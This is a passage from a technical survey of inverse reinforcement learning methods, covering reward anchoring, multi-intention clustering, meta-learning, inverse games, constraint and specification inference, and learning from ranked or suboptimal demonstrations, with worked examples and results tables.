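One early response, *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), keeps an action-dependent reward but ties the shaping term to empowerment, a measure of how much an agent's actions influence what happens next. This picks one of many possible splits between reward and shaping, but the demonstrations can't confirm that it is the right one. *Deep PQR* (2020) instead uses the econometricians' solution. It estimates the policy, then the Q-values, then the reward, and relies on an anchor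 action to make the reward unique.

Some recent applications leave the ambiguity in the reward unresolved. *Understanding electricity consumption behaviour through Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies AIRL to households, with the change in consumption from one period to the next as the only action, and acknowledges that several rewards can explain the same consumption.

### Anchoring the reward with an exit

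Lee, Sudhir and Wang (2026), in *Consumer Engagement with Sequential Content*, studied readers of serialized fiction, who can pay for the next episode, wait until it is free, or give up on the series. Lee and colleagues used giving up as the anchor. A reader who gives up gets nothing more from the series, so they set both the reward for giving up and the value of having given up to zero.

In AIRL's formula, f for leaving is then just −h(s). At the optimum it must also equal the log probability of leaving, so

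h(s) = −log π(leave | s).

That fixes h in every state, and the reward for reading follows by subtraction. Suppose 60% of readers pay for episode 5, 30% wait and 10% leave. Of those who reach episode 6, 5% leave there. With γ = 0.9, h is log 10 = 2.30 at episode 5 and log 20 = 3.00 at episode 6. The reward for paying to read episode 5 is log 0.6 + 2.30 − 0.9 × 3.00, or about −0.9. Episode 5 isn't worth its price on its own, and people buy it mainly to get to what comes next. A state-only reward could not separate wanting to read episode 5 from wanting to get past it.

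Lee and colleagues applied the method to 15 months of reading and payment records, including the text of the episodes in the state. They also allowed for different types of reader, and found that two types, one that mostly pays and one that mostly waits, accounted for nearly all purchases. Their model predicts that free access can increase a reader's later purchases by keeping them reading through weaker episodes. It therefore implies that a platform would earn more by charging for the most gripping episodes and making the weaker ones free.

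These predictions depend on the anchor, which sets the value of leaving to zero. This is wrong if readers who drop a series usually start another on the same platform, because leaving is then worth more than zero, and more to some readers than to others. *Pay Now or Wait to Unlock?*, a related study, measured the effects of shorter waits directly, using a natural experiment with 10,000 series and over a million readers. Shorter waits increased reading overall. Moderate cuts in waiting time could raise revenue, but drastic cuts could reduce paid reading, except in some series where episodes ended on strong cliffhangers.

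## Several tasks, several agents and hidden constraints

Most IRL methods assume a single reward, an assumption that fails when the data mix people or purposes. The study of serialized fiction, for example, needed separate rewards for readers who mostly pay and readers who mostly wait. Suppose two people share the car behind the ten trips. One cares only about time and made the six trips on A, the other avoids tolls and made the three on B, and the trip on C was an errand. If roadworks add two minutes to A, the single reward fitted earlier predicts that A's share will fall from 60% to 45%. But neither person would change route, because A is still the fastest and B is still the only one without a toll.

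### Sorting demonstrations by purpose

Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011), in *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, assume that each demonstration serves one of K purposes, each with its own reward, and that nobody has recorded which. They use expectation-maximization (EM), a standard way to fit a model when labels are missing. The algorithm starts with random reward weights θₖ and a random share ρₖ for each purpose, then repeats two steps:

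1. Compute the probability that demonstration i serves purpose k, zᵢₖ ∝ ρₖ Π πₖ(a | s), where πₖ is the softmax policy for θₖ and the product runs over the steps of the demonstration.
2. Set ρₖ to the average of zᵢₖ over all demonstrations, and refit θₖ by IRL, giving demonstration i a weight of zᵢₖ.

Suppose the current estimates are that one driver takes A 80% of the time, B 15% and C 5%, and the other takes A 20%, B 75% and C 5%. With equal shares, a single trip on A is 4 times as likely to be the first driver's as the second's. If one driver makes four trips on A and one on B in a week, that driver is 4⁴ × 0.2, or about 51, times as likely to be the first as the second. Single trips could not have produced these estimates, because countless pairs of drivers average out to 60% A, 30% B and 10% C, so clustering needs demonstrations that each contain several choices.

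For a new demonstration, the program uses Bayes' theorem to compute the probability of each purpose. It then follows the optimal policy for the average of the rewards, weighted by those probabilities. Bayesian IRL uses the posterior mean for the same reason.

In one test, Babeş-Vroman and colleagues mixed five paths by an expert who avoided puddles with seven by an expert who ignored them. They allowed five clusters, but the algorithm found only two distinct policies, which the other three clusters duplicated. It sensibly divided ambiguous paths between clusters, because a path that avoids puddles can also be the shortest. In a driving simulator with four styles of driver, clustering made better use of the data than either pooling all the demonstrations or learning from a new driver alone.

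The number of purposes is usually unknown. Choi and Kim (2012), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions*, infer it from the data using a Dirichlet process prior. Under this prior, a demonstration joins an existing cluster with probability proportional to the cluster's size, or starts a new one with probability proportional to a constant α. If α = 1 and nine demonstrations are already split six and three, the tenth has a 60% chance of joining the larger cluster, a 30% chance of joining the smaller, and a 10% chance of starting a new one.

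Like PolicyWalk, their sampler proposes random moves and accepts or rejects each one, but some of its moves reassign a demonstration to another cluster. The others shift a cluster's reward a small, partly random step toward higher posterior probability. The sampler was also faster than EM, because EM runs a complete IRL method for every cluster in every round.

Choi and Kim tested both approaches on a simulated highway with three types of driver and three demonstrations of each. The last two columns give the value lost by planning with the inferred reward instead of the true one.

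| Method | Clusters found | Loss on the demonstrations | Loss on a new driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate Bayesian IRL for each demonstration | – | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| EM, at most 3 clusters | 2.2 | 4.53 | 4.14 |
| EM, at most 6 clusters | 3.1 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Dirichlet process, uniform prior | 3.3 | 0.35 | 0.32 |

EM did worst when it had the correct number of clusters. It often got stuck in a poor solution that merged different drivers, and extra clusters made this easier to avoid. Both versions of EM also did worse than no clustering, so a bad grouping can hurt performance more than the additional data help it.

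In a second test, four people with different styles each played three games of Mario Bros. The Dirichlet process grouped the games correctly by player, except that it put one of the coin collector's games with the expert player's and split the enemy killer's games between two clusters. The inferred rewards also made sense, with the coin collector's giving +1.00 for a coin and −0.81 for killing an enemy. EM failed to find the four players even after 100 restarts.

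People can also change purpose partway through a demonstration. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) models this with a Markov chain, in which the current purpose determines the probabilities of the next. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (2026) instead uses a neural network to assign a weight to each purpose at every step, based on what is observable then. It treats the purposes at different steps as independent given those observations, so the computation needed to sort a demonstration's steps by purpose grows only with the number of steps times the number of purposes.

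Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2026), in *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reverse the usual order by training a network to place similar demonstrations close together, grouping them, and then running ordinary IRL on each group. The method does not need the number of groups in advance, and it can add new behavior without retraining everything. It beat Ess-InfoGAIL, an adversarial method, at both grouping and reward learning. However, grouping demonstrations by behavior may not group them by reward. A driver who takes A to save time and another who takes it to pass a bakery could end up in the same group, while one driver who commutes from two homes could end up in two.

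Mone and colleagues work with continuous states, which most methods of this kind cannot handle. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) describes a 2020 study that used EM and IRL to sort students into types by their behavior. That study had to reduce each student's situation to 17 discrete features.

### New tasks from a few demonstrations

Clustering explains the tasks in the data, but a household robot will also meet new ones, and its owner won't want to demonstrate each of them fifty times. Xu, Ratner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use earlier tasks to find a good starting point for learning the next reward. Let L be the negative log-likelihood of the demonstrations under the maximum entropy model. From starting weights θ, one training step on a task gives

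φ = θ − α∇L_train(θ).

Xu and colleagues choose θ to minimize Σ L_test(φ), summed over the earlier tasks, where L_test uses demonstrations that the training step did not. After the training step, this θ should fit many tasks well, even if it fit none well before. If drivers in a city dislike delay about equally but disagree about tolls, a good θ already has the right weight on delay, and a few trips by a new driver can be enough to learn that driver's weight on tolls.

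They trained the method on 1,004 tasks in simulated houses, with first-person images as input, then gave it five demonstrations of each new task in houses not used in training. The table shows how often the optimal policy for the learned reward succeeded.

| Starting weights | Go to an object or room | Move an object |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 89.9% | 48.1% |
| Best average fit to the earlier tasks | 89.7% | 38.3% |
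| Chosen to adapt quickly | 91.0% | 56.3% |

Behavioral cloning reached 12.0% and 3.7%. The learned starting point mattered mainly for the harder task, where starting from the best average fit was worse than starting from scratch. In a simpler navigation test, a random starting point matched the learned one after about 20 demonstrations. The method also needs known dynamics, because every training step solves a planning problem and then differentiates through the solution.

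*Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables* (Yu, Yu et al., 2019) removed the need for known dynamics by building on adversarial IRL. One network takes a single demonstration and outputs a context m, which might represent the goal's position. A second network computes the reward f(s, a, m). Training could produce an average reward for all tasks that doesn't depend on m, so the objective includes the mutual information between m and the behavior that the reward produces. This term is high only if m can be inferred from the behavior.

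The tests reused the moved wall and the disabled ant from the original adversarial IRL work, but the method had to infer the goal or direction from one demonstration.

| What the program used after the change | Maze | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| The old policy | −28.9 | −46.8 |
| A new policy, trained on one reward for all tasks | −29.1 | −76.2 |
| A new policy, trained on the inferred reward | −9.0 | 152.6 |
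| Expert | −5.4 | 331.2 |

Inferring a reward brought no such advantage when the dynamics stayed the same. On the ant, a version that learned only a policy scored 872, while the full method scored 846. *Multi-task Hierarchical Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also builds on this use of a context, for tasks that can differ in starting states and dynamics as well as rewards.

These methods need a large collection of tasks at the outset. Mendez, Shivkumar and Eaton (2018), in *Lifelong Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider a robot that learns one task after another, perhaps loading the dishwasher first and setting the table later. Breaking a glass is bad in both, so part of the reward should carry over. They write the reward weights of task t as

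θₜ = Lsₜ,

where each column of L is a reusable piece of reward, such as "don't break things," and sₜ lists how much of each piece the task needs. For each new task, the algorithm

1. runs ordinary maximum entropy IRL to get a first estimate αₜ;
2. chooses sₜ to minimize (αₜ − Ls)ᵀHₜ(αₜ − Ls) + μ‖s‖₁;
3. updates L to fit all the tasks so far.

The matrix Hₜ measures how sharply the likelihood falls as each weight moves away from αₜ. Weights that the demonstrations determine precisely therefore stay close to αₜ, and the shared pieces determine the others. The L1 penalty keeps the number of pieces per task small.

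Improving L can also improve the rewards for old tasks. Mendez and colleagues tested this on 100 tasks in a grid world and 100 simulated highway drivers. After enough tasks, the inferred rewards were more accurate than those from maximum entropy IRL alone. Recomputing s for old tasks made their rewards more accurate than those from Gaussian process IRL as well. Each grid task took 17 seconds, the same as maximum entropy IRL, while the Gaussian process method took 1,008 seconds. The computation needed per task does not grow with the number of tasks already learned.

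### When the best choice depends on other people

A driver's best route through traffic depends on which routes other drivers take, so explaining one driver's policy means taking the others into account. Game theory replaces the optimal policy with an equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing only their own behavior. The inverse problem is to find payoffs that make the observed behavior an equilibrium.

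Suppose two drivers each choose between a bridge and a tunnel. The first driver's payoffs are unknown:

| | Second driver takes the bridge | Second driver takes the tunnel |
|---|---|---|
| First driver takes the bridge | a | b |
| First driver takes the tunnel | c | d |

Every day, the first driver takes the bridge and the second takes the tunnel. This is an equilibrium for the first driver only if b ≥ d, meaning that they like having the bridge to themselves at least as much as sharing the tunnel. The payoffs a and c can be anything, because they apply only when the second driver takes the bridge, which never happens. A similar inequality relates two of the second driver's four payoffs, so the observations place no limits on four of the eight payoffs in total.

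More varied behavior rules out more payoffs. If the drivers swap roads every day according to a rota, sticking to it is worthwhile only if c ≥ a as well. A shared plan that nobody gains by breaking is called a correlated equilibrium. If each driver instead flips a coin every morning to choose a road, the first driver must be indifferent between the roads, so a + b = c + d. All of these conditions also hold if every payoff is zero, so the trivial solution fits here too.

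Real players rarely keep to an exact equilibrium. Regret measures how far they are from one by how much a player could have gained by switching actions. Suppose that on ten days the drivers took different roads eight times and met on the bridge twice. If the first driver wants to avoid company, no consistent change to that driver's choices would have helped. If the first driver wants company, taking the other road every day would have provided it on eight days instead of two. With a payoff of 1 for company, that is a regret of 0.6 per day, so it is more plausible that the driver wants to avoid company.

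Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell (2011), in *Computational Rationalization*, combined regret with maximum entropy. Their method predicts the most random joint behavior that, whatever the unknown payoff weights are, has no more regret than the observed behavior. This guarantee resembles the one Abbeel and Ng obtained by matching features, but it applies to regret instead of value.

A full table of payoffs soon becomes unmanageable. For 20 drivers and two roads, it has 20 × 2²⁰ entries, or about 21 million. If delay depends only on how many cars use each road, 40 numbers are enough. Kuleshov and Schrijvers showed in 2015 that for games with such a compact description, an algorithm can efficiently find payoffs consistent with an observed correlated equilibrium. If the algorithm must also infer the game's structure, such as which players affect each other, the problem is NP-hard in general, so there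 is probably no efficient method.

Even perfectly recovered payoffs may not predict behavior. If both drivers want only to avoid each other, there are three equilibria: the first always takes the bridge and the second the tunnel, the other way round, or each flips a coin and they meet half the time. A program that has learned the right payoffs but settles on the wrong equilibrium will take the bridge every morning and meet the other driver there. The analyst therefore also needs a rule for selecting an equilibrium.

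In 2019, Yu, Song and Ermon extended adversarial IRL to several agents. In their model, the agents keep revising their actions by softmax choice in response to one another, and the model predicts the distribution of joint actions that this process settles into. Each agent has its own discriminator and its own reward. In simulated tasks with cooperating and competing agents, the recovered rewards correlated strongly with the true ones, and the learned policies imitated the experts better than earlier methods did. But the model assumes that people adjust to each other in this way, and two neighbors, for example, could arrive at a rota in many other ways.

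Among thousands of drivers, no single one noticeably affects the traffic, and each responds only to the traffic as a whole. A mean-field game describes this situation by the distribution μ of the population over states. In equilibrium, the policy is optimal given μ, and μ stays the same when everyone follows the policy. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward*, Alkır, Saldı and colleagues (2026) take the observed μ as given and look for the policy with the highest causal entropy that matches the observed features and keeps μ unchanged. Fixing μ makes this close to an ordinary inverse reinforcement learning problem with one demonstrator.

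Alkır and colleagues use a long-run average reward, with no discounting. Discounting normally ensures that repeated use of the soft Bellman equation converges, so they had to alter the transition probabilities to restore convergence. They proved that the resulting algorithms converge for linear rewards and for a much more flexible class. In simulations of spreading malware and of consumer choice, the recovered policies closely matched the true ones.

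Fixing μ avoids the question of which equilibrium people will reach, but only while conditions stay the same. If 30% of drivers use the bridge today, the method can infer how drivers trade delay against tolls at that level of traffic. A higher toll changes that share, and predicting the new one means solving the game again, which may have several solutions.

### What the demonstrator avoids

Sometimes a program is given the goal but not the rules. A delivery robot may be programmed to reach the kitchen quickly, but not given the rule against crossing the operating theater. In 2020, Scobee and Sastry addressed this case by starting with a known reward and the maximum entropy model of behavior, then looking for forbidden states or actions that would explain why the demonstrator passed up good alternatives.

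Forbidding something that the demonstrator never did raises the probability of everything else. Suppose the driver's earlier weights are known and predict 60% of trips on A, 30% on B and 10% on C, but the driver then makes ten trips, all on A. If B is forbidden, A's predicted share rises to 86%, and the ten trips become 35 times as likely. Forbidding C too multiplies their likelihood by another 4.7. Forbidding an unused route always raises the likelihood, so the algorithm needs a stopping rule. It adds the most helpful constraint at each step and stops when the improvement falls below a threshold. In this example, the log-likelihood gain per trip is 0.36 for B and then 0.15 for C, so with a threshold of 0.2 the algorithm forbids only B.

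Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, combined this search with clustering to handle people who have different preferences but obey the same rules. They tested it on a small grid with ten demonstrations from someone who liked grass and ten from someone who liked rocks, neither of whom could enter water. The algorithm had to infer both sets of preferences and the constraint. It correctly marked the water as forbidden, but it also marked several harmless squares that neither person had any reason to visit. Demonstrators with more varied goals would reduce such errors, since a square that nobody has a reason to enter provides no evidence about the rules.

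In 2021, Malik and colleagues extended constraint inference to continuous states and unknown dynamics. They represent the constraint with a neural network and alternate between training a policy that respects the current constraint and adjusting the constraint to exclude behavior that appears in the policy but not in the demonstrations.

A large enough penalty produces the same behavior as a constraint until conditions change, so it is not obvious that constraints need separate treatment. If the driver above is free to take B but dislikes it with a penalty of 10, the expected share of trips on B is about one in 51,000, which is too small to distinguish from a ban in any realistic record. But the penalty is equivalent to about 33 minutes of driving, so if an accident adds an hour to A and C, this driver takes B, while a driver who is forbidden to use it sits in the queue.

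Limits on averages, such as "at most one hard brake per trip on average," are even closer to penalties. Maximizing a reward r while keeping an expected cost c below a limit generally leads to the same behavior as maximizing r − λc, for some multiplier λ. But the right multiplier depends on the environment. A penalty that keeps hard braking below the limit in light traffic may be too small at rush hour.

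Earlier methods learned the constraint, the multiplier and the policy in three nested loops. In 2024, Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth tried ordinary IRL instead, dropping the separate multiplier and learning the penalty directly as a correction to the known reward. On a set of continuous-control benchmarks, their method performed at least as well as the earlier ones and was easier to tune and to adapt to offline data. The extra loop therefore seems unnecessary for these tasks, but the results don't show that a learned penalty can safely replace a rule in conditions where the two would lead to different actions.

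### Tasks with a memory

Some rules depend on what has already happened. Someone returning a rental car has to fill the tank first, so arriving at the depot is good or bad depending on whether they have done so. A reward that depends only on the current junction cannot express this. If the designer knows the rule, they can add whether the tank has been filled to the state, which turns 50 junctions into 100 states. In IRL the rule is unknown, so the designer doesn't know which part of the past to record. Recording all of it is impractical, since 20 turns with three options each give about 3.5 billion histories.

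Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia (2019), in *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, replace the reward with a specification φ, the set of all complete paths that count as success. They look for the specification that maximizes

P(demonstrations | φ) · P(φ)

over a given class of candidates. A path earns a fixed reward if it satisfies φ and nothing otherwise, and the maximum causal entropy model then gives the probability of each action.

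Suppose a robot can reach a yellow tile by a short path, on which the wind has a 20% chance of blowing it onto a red tile, or by a long path that is safe. If the task is only to reach yellow, both paths succeed and the robot takes each half the time. If the task also forbids touching red and success is worth 5, the short path is worth 4 on average and the long one 5, so the robot takes the long path 73% of the time. Ten trips that all use the long path are therefore about 45 times as likely under the stricter task. Failed attempts can also be evidence for the stricter task, if the robot keeps steering away from red and the wind blows it there anyway.

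Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia avoid listing every history by merging those that leave the same possible futures. In the rental car example, all routes that reach a given junction after the driver has bought fuel can share one entry. They store the result as a binary decision diagram, a compact graph of yes-or-no questions. They proved that the diagram's size grows at most linearly with the length of the task and only slightly faster than linearly with the number of actions. Earlier work had searched for rules in temporal logic, a formal language with terms like "always" and "until," and translated each rule into an automaton, a small machine that tracks progress through the task. That approach was slow even on problems with two states and two actions.

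Specifications are also easier to combine than rewards. If a robot has learned "reach the yellow tile" and "avoid lava" as rewards of 10 and −5, adding them produces a robot that will cross lava to reach yellow. Combining the two as specifications gives the set of paths that satisfy both, which excludes any path through lava. However, some specifications may fit the demonstrations equally well. If every demonstration ends at the yellow tile, "never touch red" and "don't touch red until you reach yellow" have the same likelihood, and only the prior can distinguish them.

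## Flawed, ranked and video demonstrations, from 2017

Most IRL methods search for a reward that makes the demonstrations look good, so they tend to inherit the demonstrator's faults. Feature matching reproduces the driver's detour on C one day in ten. Maximum entropy methods treat such departures as random, so a program that plans with the fitted reward drops the detour. But neither approach can distinguish a mistake the driver makes every day from a preference.

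To beat the demonstrator, a program needs information that the demonstrations lack. Syed and Schapire's game got it from a designer who knew which features were good. It can also come from someone's opinion of the demonstrations, since people who fold shirts badly can often tell which of two attempts went better. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, worked out how accurate the resulting reward has to be. Suppose it is a weighted sum of features, with absolute weights that sum to at most 1, and is off by at most e in any state. A policy trained on it is guaranteed to beat the demonstrator if

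demonstrator's shortfall > d + 2e/(1 − γ),

where the shortfall is the gap between the demonstrator's value and the best achievable, and d is the largest difference between the trained policy's feature expectations and those of the truly optimal policy. With γ = 0.9 and e = 0.01, the last term is 0.2. A demonstrator who falls short by less than that leaves no room for the guarantee.

### Learning from a ranking

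Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, start with demonstrations ranked from worst to best. Their method, T-REX (trajectory-ranked reward extrapolation), looks for a reward that explains the ranking. It uses the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons, which dates from 1952:

P(τⱼ ranks above τᵢ) = exp(R(τⱼ)) / (exp(R(τᵢ)) + exp(R(τⱼ))),

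where R(τ) is the total reward along trajectory τ. The loss is minus the logarithm of this probability, summed over all pairs in which τⱼ really does rank higher. The same loss later became standard for learning from human comparisons of language model answers.

Suppose the driver ranks B above A, despite having taken A twice as often. With the softmax estimates of 0.3 per minute and 0.5 per toll, A has a total penalty of 3.5 and B has 4.2. The model then gives the driver's ranking a probability of 33%, for a loss of 1.10. If the penalty per toll is raised to 1.5, the probability rises to 57% and the loss falls to 0.55. A program that optimizes this second reward takes B every day, so it follows the driver's ranking more consistently than the driver did. The all-zero reward is no longer a perfect fit, because it gives every comparison a probability of 50% and a loss of 0.69.

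T-REX fits the reward by ordinary supervised learning, without recorded actions and without running reinforcement learning in an inner loop. Twelve demonstrations give only 66 pairs, so T-REX trains on thousands of pairs of short clips cut from them, and the clip from the better demonstration is labeled the better one. Some of these labels are wrong, because a lower-ranked demonstration can include stretches of good play. Reinforcement learning then trains a policy on the finished reward.

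On Atari games, T-REX's demonstrations came from partly trained programs, and its reward network took the screen as input, with the score hidden. GAIL received ten demonstrations comparable to the best one given to T-REX.

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 356 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 0.3 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 0.3 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 0 |
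| Pong | −6 | −2 | −21 |
| Q\*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 0 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 0 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 370 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games, although each score is the best of three training runs. Its most striking result, in Q\*bert, is the least convincing. The learned reward predicted the true scores of new games poorly, and the policy had found a repeatable trick, luring an enemy off the edge, that appeared in none of the demonstrations. In Hero, which involves a maze and several competing goals, T-REX scored zero.

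The results for simulated bodies were similarly mixed. When the best half-cheetah demonstration covered 12.5 units of distance, T-REX's policy covered 46.9. When the best covered 89.9, the policy covered 143.4, compared with 199.1 for a policy trained on the true reward. But on the ant, T-REX's policy covered only 7.3 units, while the best demonstration covered 54.6. The policies in these tests also received the benchmark's usual penalty for effort, so the learned reward was not their only training signal.

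These rankings came from the true scores, which nobody would have in practice, so Brown and colleagues also paid online workers to compare videos of the Atari demonstrations. The workers' majority vote was right for 59% to 88% of the pairs, depending on the game. T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games, but it scored almost nothing in Enduro, where the workers were least accurate. Ranking a learner's later attempts above its earlier ones also worked fairly well for the simulated bodies, so watching someone practice may sometimes be enough.

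### Making a ranking out of noise

Old recordings usually come without rankings. D-REX (disturbance-based reward extrapolation), the method that Brown and colleagues proposed alongside their guarantee, creates them automatically:

1. Clone the demonstrator's policy.
2. Run the clone with increasing amounts of noise, so that it acts at random 2%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the time.
3. Rank every run with less noise above every run with more.
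4. Apply T-REX.

D-REX assumes that the demonstrator is better than chance and that more noise means worse performance. On average, performance fell almost steadily with noise in two control tasks and seven Atari games. D-REX beat the best demonstration on all of them except Pong. In Beam Rider, it scored 7,220 against the best demonstration's 2,216. Survival and score often go together in games, so the group also trained a policy on a reward of 1 for every step survived. D-REX outscored that policy in every game but Pong.

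In the three-route example, if the driver's own trips are ranked above trips chosen completely at random, the loss is lowest when each route's reward is the logarithm of how often the driver takes it, plus a constant. That gives about −0.30 per minute and −0.50 per toll, the same values as the softmax model. A program that optimizes this reward always takes A, without the driver's occasional detours. But this automatic ranking can't show that the driver actually prefers B, as the explicit ranking could. Noise disrupts good and bad habits alike, so D-REX ranks a consistent mistake as part of good performance.

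Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020), in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, identified a different problem, which is that the ranking loss uses only the order of the noise levels. If three runs have total rewards r₁ > r₂ > r₃, and r₁ and r₃ are fixed, the loss is lowest when r₂ is exactly halfway between them, whether the middle run had 50% noise or 1%. In practice the network can't set the three totals independently, because it has to give similar states similar rewards, but the loss still favours the midpoint even when the noise level implies a different value.

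Chen and colleagues measured how performance really falls with noise in ten environments. An S-shaped curve,

σ(η) = c / (1 + exp(−k(η − x₀))) + y₀,

with η as the noise level, explained 99.6% of the variation on average, compared with 81% under D-REX's assumption. Their method, SSRR, first runs adversarial IRL on the demonstrations to get a rough reward and a policy. It adds noise to the policy, fits the curve to the rough rewards of the noisy runs, and trains a new reward network to make each run's total equal σ(η). The rough reward has to be reasonable for noisy behavior too, so they also add noise while training it.

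| Task | Best demonstration | D-REX | SSRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 1,085 | 1,619 | 2,853 |
| Hopper | 1,253 | 1,574 | 3,298 |
| Ant | 1,202 | 2,185 | 3,944 |

For both methods, the group trained the policy on whichever of five learned rewards correlated best with the true one, which nobody could do in real use. The corrected loss also explains only part of SSRR's advantage. When both methods used runs from a cloned policy, as D-REX normally does, their rewards were about equally accurate on the ant (correlations of 0.65 and 0.62 with the true reward) and useless on the hopper. With runs from plain adversarial IRL, SSRR was clearly ahead only on the ant. It was clearly ahead on all three tasks only with runs from noisy adversarial training.

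They also taught a robot arm a topspin stroke in table tennis from five mediocre demonstrations, given by moving the arm by hand. The learned stroke succeeded 75% of the time, compared with 20% for plain adversarial IRL, and its successful returns were 32% faster than the demonstrated ones.

Adding random noise to a policy is a crude way to produce poor performance. In *Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration*, Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2021) point out that the damage depends on whether the noise hits a critical moment, and that noisy runs may cover only a narrow range of failures. They degraded the policy in systematic ways instead, and the learned rewards were at least as accurate. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) adds that performance may not fall steadily as noise increases in more complex tasks, and that D-REX treats all the demonstrations as equally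 skilled. Its method infers different levels of expertise from the data.

### What the bounds caught

A learned reward can be badly wrong when it extrapolates beyond the demonstrations. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) therefore introduced Bayesian REX, which computes a posterior over rewards from ranked demonstrations. Its likelihood replaces the softmax over Q-values used in earlier Bayesian methods with the Bradley–Terry probability, so evaluating a candidate reward requires no planning. A pre-trained network turns each screen into 64 features, and the method samples only the weights on these features. It sums the features of each demonstration once, after which a laptop can draw 100,000 samples in about five minutes. Standard Bayesian IRL would take over ten hours to draw a single sample.

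The posterior gives a range of predicted values for any policy. The group used the 5th percentile as a cautious estimate, similar to the earlier quantile bounds on policy loss, and tested it on policies that might exploit the learned reward.

| Policy | True score | Mean prediction | 5th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider: trained player | 2,587 | 57.6 | 31.5 |
| Beam Rider: does nothing | 0 | 102.5 | −1,557.1 |
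| Breakout: weak player | 1.9 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Breakout: better player | 41.2 | 13.9 | 6.2 |
| Breakout: never releases the ball | 0 | 41.2 | 1.0 |
| Breakout: trained on the most probable reward | 401 | 98.2 | −370.2 |

In Beam Rider, doing nothing keeps the game going until the emulator times out after about 100,000 steps, so even a tiny reward per step adds up. The mean prediction ranked this policy above a competent player, but the 5th percentile revealed the problem. The 5th-percentile bound worked less well in Breakout, where it ranked the policy that never releases the ball above the weak player and rated the best player as the riskiest. That player cleared bricks in the upper rows, which no demonstration had reached, so the posterior left open the possibility that hitting them was bad.

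A low bound can therefore mean that a policy is either bad or unfamiliar, and a person can easily tell which by watching it play. When the group ranked one game by each of the two suspect policies and reran the inference, the bound for the best player rose to 289 and the bound for the policy that never releases the ball fell to −13.5.

Bayesian REX also correctly ranked four human games of Beam Rider, including one by a player who moved and fired convincingly but tried to miss. On small problems, though, ordinary Bayesian IRL did much better when there were more than five optimal demonstrations and no rankings.

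### Mixed feedback and several flawed demonstrators

A teacher may have a few good demonstrations, a few failures and some opinions about the learner's own attempts. Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, turn all of these into rankings. Good demonstrations rank above everything the learner does, and failures rank below it. For each trajectory τ in a ranking, their method, LEOPARD, maximizes

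exp(βR(τ)) / (exp(βR(τ)) + Σ exp(βR(τ′))),

where the sum covers every trajectory τ′ ranked below τ. With only two trajectories, this is the Bradley–Terry formula.

With good demonstrations and comparisons on four simulated tasks, LEOPARD clearly beat the usual sequence of IRL followed by fine-tuning on comparisons. On the half-cheetah, it scored 5,650 against 1,540. But a program produced all the feedback from the true reward, so the tests don't cover real teachers' inconsistencies. With the amount of feedback held roughly constant, replacing some good demonstrations with failures cut the ant's score from 3,000 to 754 but raised the score in a cliff-walking task from 580 to 883. LEOPARD also ranks the good demonstrations above everything the learner will ever do, even if the learner surpasses its teacher, which partly brings back the old problem.

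Rankings don't help when demonstrators are equally flawed in different ways. Kim and colleagues extend feasible reward sets, which originally assumed an optimal demonstrator, to handle several flawed ones. A reward belongs to the set if, under that reward, each demonstrator k falls short of the optimum by at most a given amount εₖ.

Suppose two drivers share the same preferences, and each wastes at most the equivalent of one minute per trip. One always takes route A, which takes 10 minutes and has a toll equivalent to t more minutes. The other always takes route B, which takes the equivalent of 14 minutes. The first driver's habit implies that t is at most 5, and the second's implies that it is at least 3. Together, their habits place t between 3 and 5 without assuming that either driver is optimal.

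Kim and colleagues tested this on grids with 20 hidden shortcuts, where each demonstrator knew only one. They measured how far the truly optimal behavior fell short under the recovered reward. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, this error fell from 0.39 to 0.04, while a maximum entropy method's error stayed near 0.55. Pooling the data doesn't help maximum entropy because 19 of the 20 demonstrators walk past any given shortcut. In a small language model test, each of five demonstrators could use only one of five arithmetic tools correctly. The learned model preferred a correct answer to a nearly correct one 75% of the time with all five demonstrators, while the maximum entropy version averaged 32%, which is worse than guessing.

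The weak point is that someone has to supply the allowances. If they are too small, the set excludes the true reward, and if they are too large, it excludes very little. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with generous values and tightening them while checking performance on held-out data.

### The wrong model of mistakes

The softmax model treats people's mistakes as random, but people also make systematic ones. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied how much a slightly wrong model of the demonstrator distorts the inferred reward. They first showed that when actions are continuous, one can always construct a demonstrator who is almost indistinguishable from the assumed model but whose behavior leads to a very wrong reward. The construction changes the demonstrator's probabilities only at the exact actions in the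 data set, so it is unlikely to describe a real person.

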